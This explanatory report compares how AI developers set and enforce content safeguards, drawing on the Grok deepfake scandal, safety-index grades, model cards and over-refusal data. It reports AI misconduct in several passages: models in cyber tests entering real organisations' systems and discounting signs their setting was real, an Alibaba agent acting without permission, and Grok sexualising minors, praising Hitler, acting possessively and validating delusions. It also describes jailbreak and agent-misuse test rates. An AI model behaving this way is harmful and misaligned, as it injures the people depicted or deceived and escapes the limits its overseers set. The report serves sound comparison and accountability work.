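# How AI developers differ on safeguards, and how users and regulators respond

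## What a safety posture is and where to read it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few other companies build the large AI models behind today's chatbots and image generators. Without safeguards, such a model will attempt almost anything a user asks for, so each company decides what its models should refuse, and these decisions differ. A company's safety posture is what it says its models will refuse, what it builds to enforce that, and what it does when the safeguards fail. A content safeguard is any measure that stops a model from producing or spreading a kind of output. Examples include trained refusals, filters, age checks and account bans.

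The differences drew wide attention in January 2026, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of women and children at users' request. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI the following month and has since renamed it twice, most recently to SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). Its web address is still x.ai.

### Where an image request can stop

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a woman he does not know and asks a chatbot to make her appear naked. Several separate things could stop him, and OpenAI has described most of them for ChatGPT.

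Safeguards start with training. OpenAI runs classifiers over its training data to reduce harmful material, including sexual content involving minors, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026). Developers also train the chat model, which receives the request, to decline some kinds of task.

The next layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, then instructions from developers (businesses that build on its models), and then the user's. A user's instruction to ignore the rules should therefore fail. Users may not know that system messages exist. A company can rewrite them without retraining the model, so it can tighten or loosen this layer quickly.

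The input filter is separate software. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policy before the image generator receives it. A second model then examines the words and the uploaded photograph together. Checking them together matters here because the photograph is harmless by itself and a carefully worded instruction might be too. If the request passes, the second model also acts as an output filter, inspecting the finished picture before the user sees it.

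OpenAI tested this whole arrangement on prompts it wrote to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, with the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, the system blocked 89.1% of attempts, turned 10.4% into harmless pictures and let 0.52% through. Across all categories, 1.09% got through. These rates are for hostile prompts, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user sees a forbidden image. But 0.52% is roughly one attempt in 190, so a user who keeps trying could eventually get one through.

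An age check is a safeguard based on who the user is. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the topics discussed, the hours of use and the age of the account. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get less gore and less sexual or romantic roleplay. An adult misjudged as a minor can verify their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Age checks matter for material that a company allows only to adults, so they do little for the woman in the photograph, since OpenAI forbids sexual deepfakes for adults too.

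Account enforcement targets the person, usually after the attempted misuse. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025) reports that the company banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025 and received 35,000 appeals.

If the man gets his picture and posts it, the remaining safeguard is removal by the platform. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image shared without consent, along with any known identical copies, whether the image is real or AI-made. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026, with possible penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The 48 hours start only when someone makes a request, so in practice somebody has to find the picture first.

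### Promising, building and enforcing

A company can ban a use of its product without building safeguards against it, or add safeguards without dealing with the content that already got through. Both happened publicly at xAI. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect that January, barred users from sexualising children and from depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that a year later Grok made and published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent breach of xAI's rules.

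The technical barrier came afterwards, in mid-January, when xAI announced measures to stop the Grok account on its social network X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Months after that pledge, sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on Grok.com, and they disappeared only after press inquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Someone who had read only the 2025 policy would have expected most of these images never to exist. By August the written rules had also become more specific, with SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) explicitly banning "undressing or nudifying real persons".

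### What the documents can and cannot show

A usage policy is a company's rules for its users. It lists what the company reserves the right to punish, but readers can learn very little from it about what the model will do when someone asks. The rules are also often vague. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), at the think tank The Future of Free Speech, read the terms of eight developers. Only Mistral AI, a French company, precisely listed the groups that its hate-speech rule protects, and xAI had no hate-speech rule.

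A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, last revised in August 2026 according to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026), and Anthropic's is its constitution for Claude. Such a document helps readers tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice, but it is also partly aspirational. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says its spec is a target, usually zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It also says the spec covers the model but leaves out much of the product around it, such as monitoring and policy enforcement.

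OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models meet that target. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six of the company's models on 596 short conversations and used one of them, GPT-5 Thinking, to grade all the replies. GPT-4o complied with the specification 72% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking, the grader itself, scored highest at 89%. The prompts were text-only and mostly simple everyday requests, and nobody was trying to trick the models, so compliance would probably be lower if someone did. Still, few companies publish anything comparable, and the results at least show that the models do not always behave as promised.

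Model cards, which developers also call system cards, report a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. They contain the most numbers, but the company chooses the tests and the product tested. In the image card above, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts and automated labels that may contain errors, and none of the reductions in unsafe images from the previous version was statistically significant. Results from one product also may not apply to another. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer complained that the filter refused image requests sent through the programming interface, although the same requests always succeeded in ChatGPT. This is only one user's report, but it is a reason to check which product a tester used.

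Incident records show that a failure happened, but rarely how often. Companies write some of these records. Anthropic (2026), for example, published a threat report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and chose which cases to present. Journalists write others, and they cover the failures they can see. Grok posted its pictures on a public social network where any reporter could see them, while the same failure in a private chat might leave no public trace. This difference in visibility may explain some of the gap between Grok's record and its rivals'.

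Outside grades avoid the problem of a company assessing itself, but they depend on what the graders value. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked Grok 4 first of eight models for its "free-speech culture", with 65% of the possible points. Three months later Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for families, faulted Grok for harmful output even in its Kids Mode and for widespread deepfakes. Both assessments can be right because they judge different things. Another set of outside grades is the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies for the Future of Life Institute.

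### Severe risks, and the difference between strict and open

A safety framework is a company's published plan for severe risks, stating which model abilities call for which safeguards. It generally doesn't cover cases like that of the woman in the photograph. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, covers twelve such plans. The dangers they most often address are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Cohere's plan is an exception because it lists child sexual exploitation.

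The two kinds of safeguard also take effect under different conditions. A rule against sexual deepfakes applies however capable the model is, whereas a framework's protections usually take effect when tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's image card contains both kinds. OpenAI's image models did not reach its "High" threshold for biological risk, but the company applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. A company could be careful about pathogens but not deepfakes, or the reverse, so evidence about how it handles one is weak evidence about how it handles the other.

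Strictness and openness also vary separately. Strictness is how much a company's models refuse, and openness is how much the company discloses about what they refuse and why. In the Future of Free Speech study, Alibaba's Qwen3 model answered only 53% of a set of lawful but controversial prompts, and the company scored zero for both transparency towards users and disclosure about training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered 73%, the second-lowest share, yet Anthropic had published the most detailed definition of disinformation of the eight companies.

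xAI is harder to place. Grok 4 answered every prompt, and xAI warned users in its terms of service that they might meet crude humour, sexual situations or violence, which is permissive and candid. On how it trained the model, xAI disclosed almost nothing. Openness also carries a penalty in any comparison, because a company that publishes its failure rates gives critics something to quote.

### Over-refusal and the case for permissive rules

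Over-refusal means refusing a harmless or legitimate request, and it is the main drawback of a strict safeguard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports how often it happened with an image generator. OpenAI built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to break the safeguards. With prompt and output filters alone, the system produced unsafe output 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of the time. Adding refusals by the chat model reduced unsafe output to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm, since almost anyone would accept it to block sexual images of children, but many would not accept it to block political cartoons.

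The free-expression argument starts from cases like the cartoons. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues asked models to argue contested positions, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's sport or whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. They argue that a chatbot that refuses lawful topics narrows public debate for everyone who relies on it. Between their 2024 and 2025 tests, the share of prompts answered rose from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI, although the models and the number of prompts also changed.

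Companies make a related argument that adults should be free to choose for themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting people explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presents age checks as a way to "treat adults like adults". On this view, a company that can tell adults from children has less reason to apply children's limits to everyone.

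Neither argument gives much support to the man with the photograph, because the woman in it has not agreed to what he, as an adult, has chosen. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues kept illegal content out of their test and call safeguards "natural and necessary". But a badly drafted rule can restrict too much even in cases like this. When xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, Masnick (2026) condemned such apps in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* but still judged the law overbroad and unconstitutional.

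### What a lax company might change

A company with visibly weak safeguards harms people directly. It might also affect its rivals' rules, its users' expectations, or regulators' attention.

Competing AI companies might loosen their rules to keep customers. OpenAI states in the Model Spec that it trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be "less competitive in an open market". It is referring to businesses that build on its models, but the same logic could apply to the companies that make the models. It would be a race to the bottom if each company lowered its safeguards because others had lower ones, and all ended up worse off than if all had kept theirs. Good evidence of this would be a company that relaxes a rule after a laxer rival gains users and gives the rival as its reason, whether in internal papers or in a published clause that ties its safeguards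 to what competitors do. Rivals that keep or tighten their rules would be evidence against it. Timing alone is weak evidence, because competition from Grok could explain the fall in refusals between 2024 and 2025, but so could better training or complaints about over-refusal unrelated to Grok.

Users' expectations could move either way. If people came to see weak safeguards as normal, they would complain less about failures and gradually move to products with fewer limits. If a scandal made them value safeguards more, some would leave products with weak ones or pay for stricter ones. Surveys need to be paired with data on what people do, because people may support a safeguard in principle but object once it affects them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in ChatGPT's teen mode and resented having to hand over more personal details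 to get out.

Investigations that target the lax company first, or laws written in response to its failures, would be evidence that regulators respond to differences in safeguards. Investigations that target strict and lax companies alike would be evidence against this, as would laws that came before the failures. For example, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May 2025, more than seven months before the Grok images of January 2026.

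## Nine developers compared by documents, grades and incidents

Judging whether a lax company changes what its rivals do requires knowing which companies are lax. OpenAI and xAI both ban sexual deepfakes but have very different records on them, so written rules aren't enough to identify lax companies. Grades from outside groups, test results and incidents are better evidence, though each has gaps.

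The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, news reports, published test results and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. Their letter grades convert to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the grades within each of six domains, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's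 overall score.

Current Harms is the domain closest to content safeguards. Its nine indicators include four sets of safety benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run on different models), watermarking of AI output, privacy, each company's record of serious incidents and the military use of its models. The institute did not fix how much each indicator should count, so reviewers could differ on whether a scandal outweighed good benchmark results.

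The table gives the main results. "Framework" means a published safety framework for severe risks, and the last column gives one of the index's main concerns about each company's current harms.

| Developer | Overall score | Current Harms | Information Sharing | Framework | Leading concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B+ | Yes | Military work |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | Yes | Lawsuits over self-harm and deaths |
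| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | Yes | Lawsuits over self-harm and deaths |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | Yes | Children's safety |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | D | No | US allegations of military ties, which it denies |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | D | No | An AI agent that acted without permission |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes | Sexualised images, including of minors |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | D- | No | Weak benchmark results |
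| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | No | Weak benchmark results |

The overall numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades. The index's summary table gives OpenAI a C for its 2.28, while the text gives it a C+. xAI received an F for its 0.65, but would have received a D- for 0.7.

Overall rank is a poor guide to content safeguards. Meta came fourth overall, and the reviewers recognised its more detailed safety framework, but it finished below both Z.ai and Alibaba on current harms. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and pointed to a $375 million jury finding. Alibaba has no safety framework, but its models did better on safety benchmarks than the reviewers expected.

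xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition, in winter 2025, to seventh. The reviewers cited the mass generation of sexual images of children and people's use of Grok to undress others in pictures. Some of the fall may come from a change in the index, because the indicator for serious incidents was new. xAI also failed to return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so the reviewers had less to go on.

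### What the index can miss

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, and content safeguards are only part of one domain. A company could therefore raise its score by publishing a whistleblower policy, without changing how its chatbot answers.

The institute acknowledges that it relies on company disclosures it cannot verify, and that it has difficulty telling poor practice from poor disclosure. One reviewer described the Current Harms domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". For example, benchmarks miss suicides and delusions linked to chatbots. The institute advises treating a good benchmark result as a minimum.

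The index also reflects its publisher's priorities. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A whole domain, Existential Safety, covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and the highest grade there was a D+. Someone who cares mainly about deepfakes or teenagers in crisis might reasonably give that domain less weight.

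Rankings based on free expression differ considerably from those based on safety. The 2025 free-expression ranking by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues put xAI first, but it is not simply the safety ranking in reverse. Alibaba's model refused the most in that study, yet the company came only sixth for safety, so refusing a lot does not by itself earn a good safety grade.

Refusals also differ in ways that neither ranking's headline score measures. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked models for political criticism and got refusals in many forms. Some were very short and gave no explanation, while others cited the law, company policy or safety. A user who gets a reason can at least object to it or try another model. The board also worries more broadly that a foundation model, a large model on which many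 products run, can suppress political criticism in all of those products without their users realising it.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores what companies disclose, indicator by indicator, in its December 2025 transparency index. The center's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a zero for how it informs users that it builds its model with data from their use of its products.

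The safety index's Information Sharing domain combines several kinds of openness. Anthropic did best, and the institute credits it with publishing its behaviour specification and system prompts. The domain also covers lobbying on AI safety laws and reporting incidents to governments, so a good grade doesn't guarantee that users can find out what a chatbot will refuse.

### xAI's safety framework

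xAI's failing grade does not mean that it publishes nothing. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June, almost four weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence. It covers four kinds of severe risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- manipulation that could cause large-scale harm

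Sexualised images of real people are not on the list, although xAI leaves itself room to assess other risks.

The index's reviewers had complained that nothing in xAI's procedures connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. The June framework at least commits xAI to evaluating models before wide deployment and going ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the decision also rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which an outsider would struggle to check. The emergency rules are looser still. If people are using xAI's systems in a critical incident, xAI "may" revoke their accounts, and if keeping a system running would make the danger materially worse, it "may" shut the system down temporarily.

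### Grok's model cards in sequence

xAI's model cards give a more concrete picture of what Grok refuses, though some arrived after the model. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without a card, as Fortune (2025) reported, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. A year later the gap was shorter. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, covered the launch on 9 July, five days before the date on the Grok 4.5 card.

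The next table shows the answer rate, which is the share of prohibited test requests that a model complies with, so lower is stricter. The figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and from three documents the company issued under the name SpaceXAI: the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) and the announcement *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

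| Model | Date of document | Harmful chat requests answered | Child-safety requests answered | Self-harm prompts failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 7% with reasoning, 5% without | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 0% | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | 0.93% | 0.00% | 0.84% |
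| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Differences in how xAI tested its models and reported the results weaken the evidence that Grok became much stricter between November and April and stayed that way. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI discovered that it had mistakenly tested earlier models only on the English prompts, so their results aren't comparable with Grok 4.1's. For Grok 4.20, it rounded the rates to two decimal places, which turns anything under 0.5% into zero. On a test of 3,000 prompts, that could hide up to 14 answered requests. For Grok 4.5, the company described its prompts differently, with harmful intentions that ranged from clear to well hidden, so the rise to 1.1% could reflect a laxer model or a harder test.

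Grok's refusal rate also depends on whether it is answering in chat or acting as an agent. AgentHarm is a public test of whether a model will carry out explicitly malicious tasks, such as fraud or harassment, by taking actions itself instead of just answering. Grok 4.1 with reasoning complied 14% of the time and Grok 4.20 complied 30%, even though the chat answer rate had dropped to zero.

xAI also ran an automated audit that put its models under pressure in invented scenarios. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios, down from 33% for Grok 4.1. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, however, the rate in agent scenarios was 32%, up from 20%. The company attributes this to Grok getting better at following system prompts. A business that builds on Grok writes its own instructions for the model, so this weakness could matter more in other companies' products than in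 xAI's own app.

Grok 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, failing about one prompt in 119. SpaceXAI says a model fails if it assists, refuses without directing the user to help, or misses an implied crisis. Compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on the company's standard set of attacks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public set.

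The self-harm figures look far better than what Common Sense Media found when it tested Grok in January. Grok pointed users towards help only when they mentioned self-harm very explicitly. It also built on users' delusions and encouraged them to avoid professionals. Both findings could be accurate, because Grok may have improved in between. In xAI's April audit, Grok 4.1 validated users' delusions in 8% of the relevant scenarios and Grok 4.20 in 2%.

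The two tests also covered different products. When the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards came out, customers could use the models through the programming interface, coding tools and add-ins for Microsoft Office, but not yet in Grok's consumer apps. The company built its general safety tests to resemble consumer chat, but it applies some filters only on certain products. A parent would learn little from the August figure about how the Grok app treats a distressed teenager.

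None of the four cards reports tests of the pictures that Grok makes. The Grok 4.20 card mentions that the model can call an image generator, Grok Imagine, but gives no results for it. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 produce only text. The 0.00% on child safety therefore doesn't cover sexualised pictures of children, the failure that made Grok notorious. OpenAI's September card for its image generator, by comparison, gives separate results for sexual images.

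SpaceXAI said Grok 4.7 had "an entirely new safeguard stack" and the company's best results yet on refusals and jailbreaks. The announcement has figures for cybersecurity and biology but none for general refusals, child safety or self-harm, and it does not link to a model card.

### Why answer rates cannot be ranked

Companies can't be reliably ranked by the failure rates in their cards, because each wrote its own prompts and decided what counted as a failure. OpenAI's image generator let through 1.09% of hostile prompts, and Grok 4.6 answered 0.93% of harmful requests. The lower rate doesn't show that Grok is stricter, since one company tested pictures and the other tested text.

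The mix of prompts alone can determine the result. Suppose a model refuses every blunt request but answers a fifth of the well-disguised ones. Its answer rate is 1% if 5% of the prompts are disguised, and 10% if half are. Outsiders cannot correct for this without seeing the prompts.

Companies also prohibit different things, so a company with fewer rules has fewer ways to fail its own tests. xAI trains Grok to refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, while trying not to refuse sensitive or controversial ones. If one developer allows erotic fiction for adults and another bans it, the same story counts as a violation only in the second developer's test.

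xAI's own comparisons with its rivals illustrate how much depends on the test. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known software vulnerabilities, SpaceXAI reported 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in July because the model refused every task. On HackerBench, the company's private test of hacking requests, the same model had a "harmful compliance" rate of 22.8%, against 7.8% for Grok 4.5. Opus 4.8 looks extremely strict on one test and much laxer than Grok on the other.

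A month later, SpaceXAI published the same HackerBench figures under a new label, "Harmful/Dual-Use Compliance". Dual-use requests could come from defenders as well as attackers, so some of Opus 4.8's 22.8% may have been legitimate help. The company also changed the CyberGym score for the unchanged model from 0.0% to 78.1%, because it had switched to results that Anthropic got with safeguards off.

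A company's own figures can shift just as much when it changes its grading. On xAI's version of MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure, Grok 4.20 lied 27% of the time. Grok 4.5 lied 0.67% of the time, but by then xAI had stopped counting obvious role-play as lying. Some of that improvement is probably real, but readers can't tell how much from these two numbers.

Outside tests that give every model the same prompts avoid many of these problems. LatchBio, a biology software company, checks whether models refuse disguised dangerous requests while still helping with routine research, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. Grok 4.6 came first, and according to its developer, SpaceXAI, it was the only system to score above 50% on both parts. This is a good result for a company with an F for current harms, but it concerns pathogens and has little bearing on deepfakes.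 LatchBio also found that the version of Grok then in service did much better than versions it had tested earlier, so a result may not hold for other versions with the same name.

Outside checking is limited even at the highest-graded companies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised the breadth of OpenAI's risk testing and Anthropic's tests for scheming, and found Google DeepMind's model cards slightly less detailed. But almost no developer gets an independent review of its safety tests. Some outsiders test models before release, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer them payment, which makes them less independent.

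### DeepSeek, Mistral and models anyone can download

DeepSeek and Mistral are hard to compare with the others because they disclose so little. Neither has a safety framework, neither answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and both did much worse than the other developers on safety benchmarks. The benchmark results are evidence of weak safeguards, but their lack of disclosure is harder to interpret. On whistleblowing, for instance, some reviewers found too little to evaluate at either company, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

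Both companies, like Alibaba and Z.ai, also let people download their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the models themselves. This removes most of the safeguards that might stop the man with the photograph. ChatGPT's filters, age checks and account bans all depend on OpenAI running the service. On his own computer, he could leave out the filters and write any system prompt he liked, and he would have no account that could be banned.

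A downloaded model comes only with what it learned in training, including its refusals. A user can remove even these by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. The safety index has an indicator for how well companies protect their safeguards against fine-tuning. Open weights have advantages, since researchers can examine the model and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to another company. But once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't recall their copies or tighten the safeguards in them.

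A developer can still be strict in its own app. DeepSeek could filter requests on its website while someone else runs the same model with no filter, so such a model may not have a single safety posture. This also complicates comparisons with Grok, because a journalist can hold xAI responsible for what Grok posts on X, but it is less clear who is responsible when someone has altered a model they downloaded.

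For the three Chinese companies, law replaces much of what American companies promise voluntarily. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese laws, local regulations and technical standards so that they would not judge these companies only by American and European practices. It concluded that the companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than their own safety leadership. It also criticised them for "complete passivity" in leaving existential safety to the government.

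That criticism seems a little one-sided. A company cannot rewrite a law when it becomes inconvenient, whereas the index itself records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. But a state may want to restrict speech as well as prevent harm, and China's limits on political speech may partly explain Qwen3's many refusals in the free-speech test.

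Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which the institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation. Some European compliance deadlines had not yet arrived when the index came out, so Mistral may still have to disclose more.

### Incidents at strict and lax companies

Allegations of serious harm also involve companies with higher grades. OpenAI came second in the index, and the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit that the company removed safeguards over time. Google DeepMind came third, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers pointed to lawsuits over deaths and self-harm involving Character.AI, a chatbot company with ties to Google.

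Other incidents came after the index's cut-off date for evidence. During cybersecurity tests, AI models from Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real organisations' computer systems. Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July and September 2026. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported the incidents at Meta and Google.

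These failures were unlike Grok's. The testers had not asked the models to attack real organisations, and a filter for sexual or hateful content would not have helped. The failures show that a company can be strict about what its chatbot tells the public and still fail to contain a model during testing.

Incident counts can mislead. A company that never runs demanding cyber tests won't have accidents during them, and one that doesn't examine its records may never notice its incidents. Counts also depend on how visible incidents are to outsiders. xAI observed in its previous framework, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), that reports from outsiders are less useful for AI than for social media, where users can flag what they see.

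Companies' responses to incidents may be easier to compare. The index's reviewers credited Alibaba with properly addressing the case of the agent that acted without permission, and Anthropic published an assessment of its own models' conduct. At xAI, by contrast, sexualised deepfakes continued for months after the January restrictions.

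## xAI's Grok, the chatbot sold on having fewer limits

The deepfakes that stayed on Grok.com came from a chatbot that xAI had promoted as less restricted than its rivals. The company positioned Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative to products such as ChatGPT ("woke" is a hostile term for progressive views on subjects like race and gender). xAI describes Grok as willing to answer "almost any question", according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), and has offered modes such as "unhinged", "conspiracy" and "sexy".

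Grok's pitch resembles what Musk says about speech in general. In a 2022 post quoted in TechRadar's *‘It will refuse to produce anything illegal’*, he opposed "censorship that goes far beyond the law". For a chatbot, that would mean refusing little beyond what is illegal. Critics describe Grok in similar but less flattering terms. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) calls it the "horny edgelord" (someone who tries to shock for attention) counterpart to the "more vanilla" ChatGPT and Claude.

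### Antisemitic posts and a missing model card

In July 2025 Grok began praising Adolf Hitler, making antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised "for the horrific behavior many experienced" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

xAI's account of the incident blamed Grok's system prompt. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found no such line in the system prompts that xAI had published. The company had left its prompts unprotected on the grounds that users should see what it asks Grok to do. But it updated the public copies by hand, so they could differ from the version in use.

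Outsiders can't easily test xAI's explanation, since they can't run that version of Grok with and without the line. If the explanation is right, the incident resulted partly from the marketing, because somebody at xAI turned the idea of a chatbot that offends the politically correct into an instruction, and the model's output went much further than the company presumably wanted.

Grok 4 came out the same month with related problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion on a subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's first. xAI changed the prompts again and this time published the details.

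Grok 4 also came out without a model card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers had promised to disclose what their models could do and how they assessed the risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a safety report "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also criticised xAI publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

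Marks and Barak worked for xAI's competitors. OpenAI and Google had also drawn criticism for releasing models before publishing their model cards. Still, Nolan reports that most leading developers had published some safety information about their strongest models, while xAI had released Grok 4 and earlier versions without any public test results.

xAI did publish the card that August. Whether the criticism prompted it is unknown. But the episode is at least weak evidence that researchers at rival companies treated model cards as an expected practice, and that xAI eventually went along with it.

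### Spicy mode and the companions

xAI's looser approach to sexual material was something it advertised. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy" option in Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) found photorealistic nudity among the early results. Users could turn a picture that Grok had generated into a sexualised video clip.

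The Consumer Federation of America (2025) called for an investigation that month. When it tested the tool on 11 August, Grok did not offer the Spicy option for real photographs users uploaded. But Grok would make nude videos from pictures it had generated, and a user could get those pictures to look like a particular person. The age check was a pop-up asking for a year of birth.

The federation also warned publicly that xAI could lift the limit on real photographs at any time, through "a small moderation choice", and that doing so would release "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Large numbers of such deepfakes appeared less than five months later, although people made them with image editing on X and not with Spicy mode.

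Grok's companions are animated characters for conversation and roleplay, some of them explicitly sexual. Common Sense Media tested Grok, including the companions, between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, using accounts for ages 13 to 17. It rated Grok's risk "unacceptable" overall and on seven of its eight principles, and "high" on the eighth, responsible use of data.

xAI's terms allow users from the age of 13, with a parent's permission until 18. The website didn't check ages at all, and the phone app accepted whatever age the user gave. Those who admitted to being under 18 got a reduced service with a single companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations even Good Rudi began replying in the voices of the adult companions, with sexual content.

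The adult companions also borrowed techniques from mobile games. Regular use raised a user's "relationship level", and daily streaks unlocked clothing for the character. The app sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios. Common Sense Media argues that such features create dependency. Its testers found that some companions acted possessively and compared themselves with users' real friends.

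The testers avoided sophisticated jailbreaks, so an ordinary teenager could probably have got the same results. An adult who wants erotic roleplay might see the companions as a reason to choose Grok. Good Rudi is harder to defend, whatever one's view of erotic roleplay, because xAI itself had reserved that material for adults.

### Editing a stranger's photograph in public

The January scandal began after Musk announced on 29 December 2025 that users could edit any image on X with a single click, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). A user could also reply to somebody's photograph, tag the @grok account and write an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture publicly in the same conversation.

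With most image generators, a man who wants to humiliate a woman has to get her photograph, alter it in private and then find somewhere to publish the result. With Grok on X, he could do all of this in one short reply. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that the woman also got a notification each time, so Grok delivered the harassment as well as producing it.

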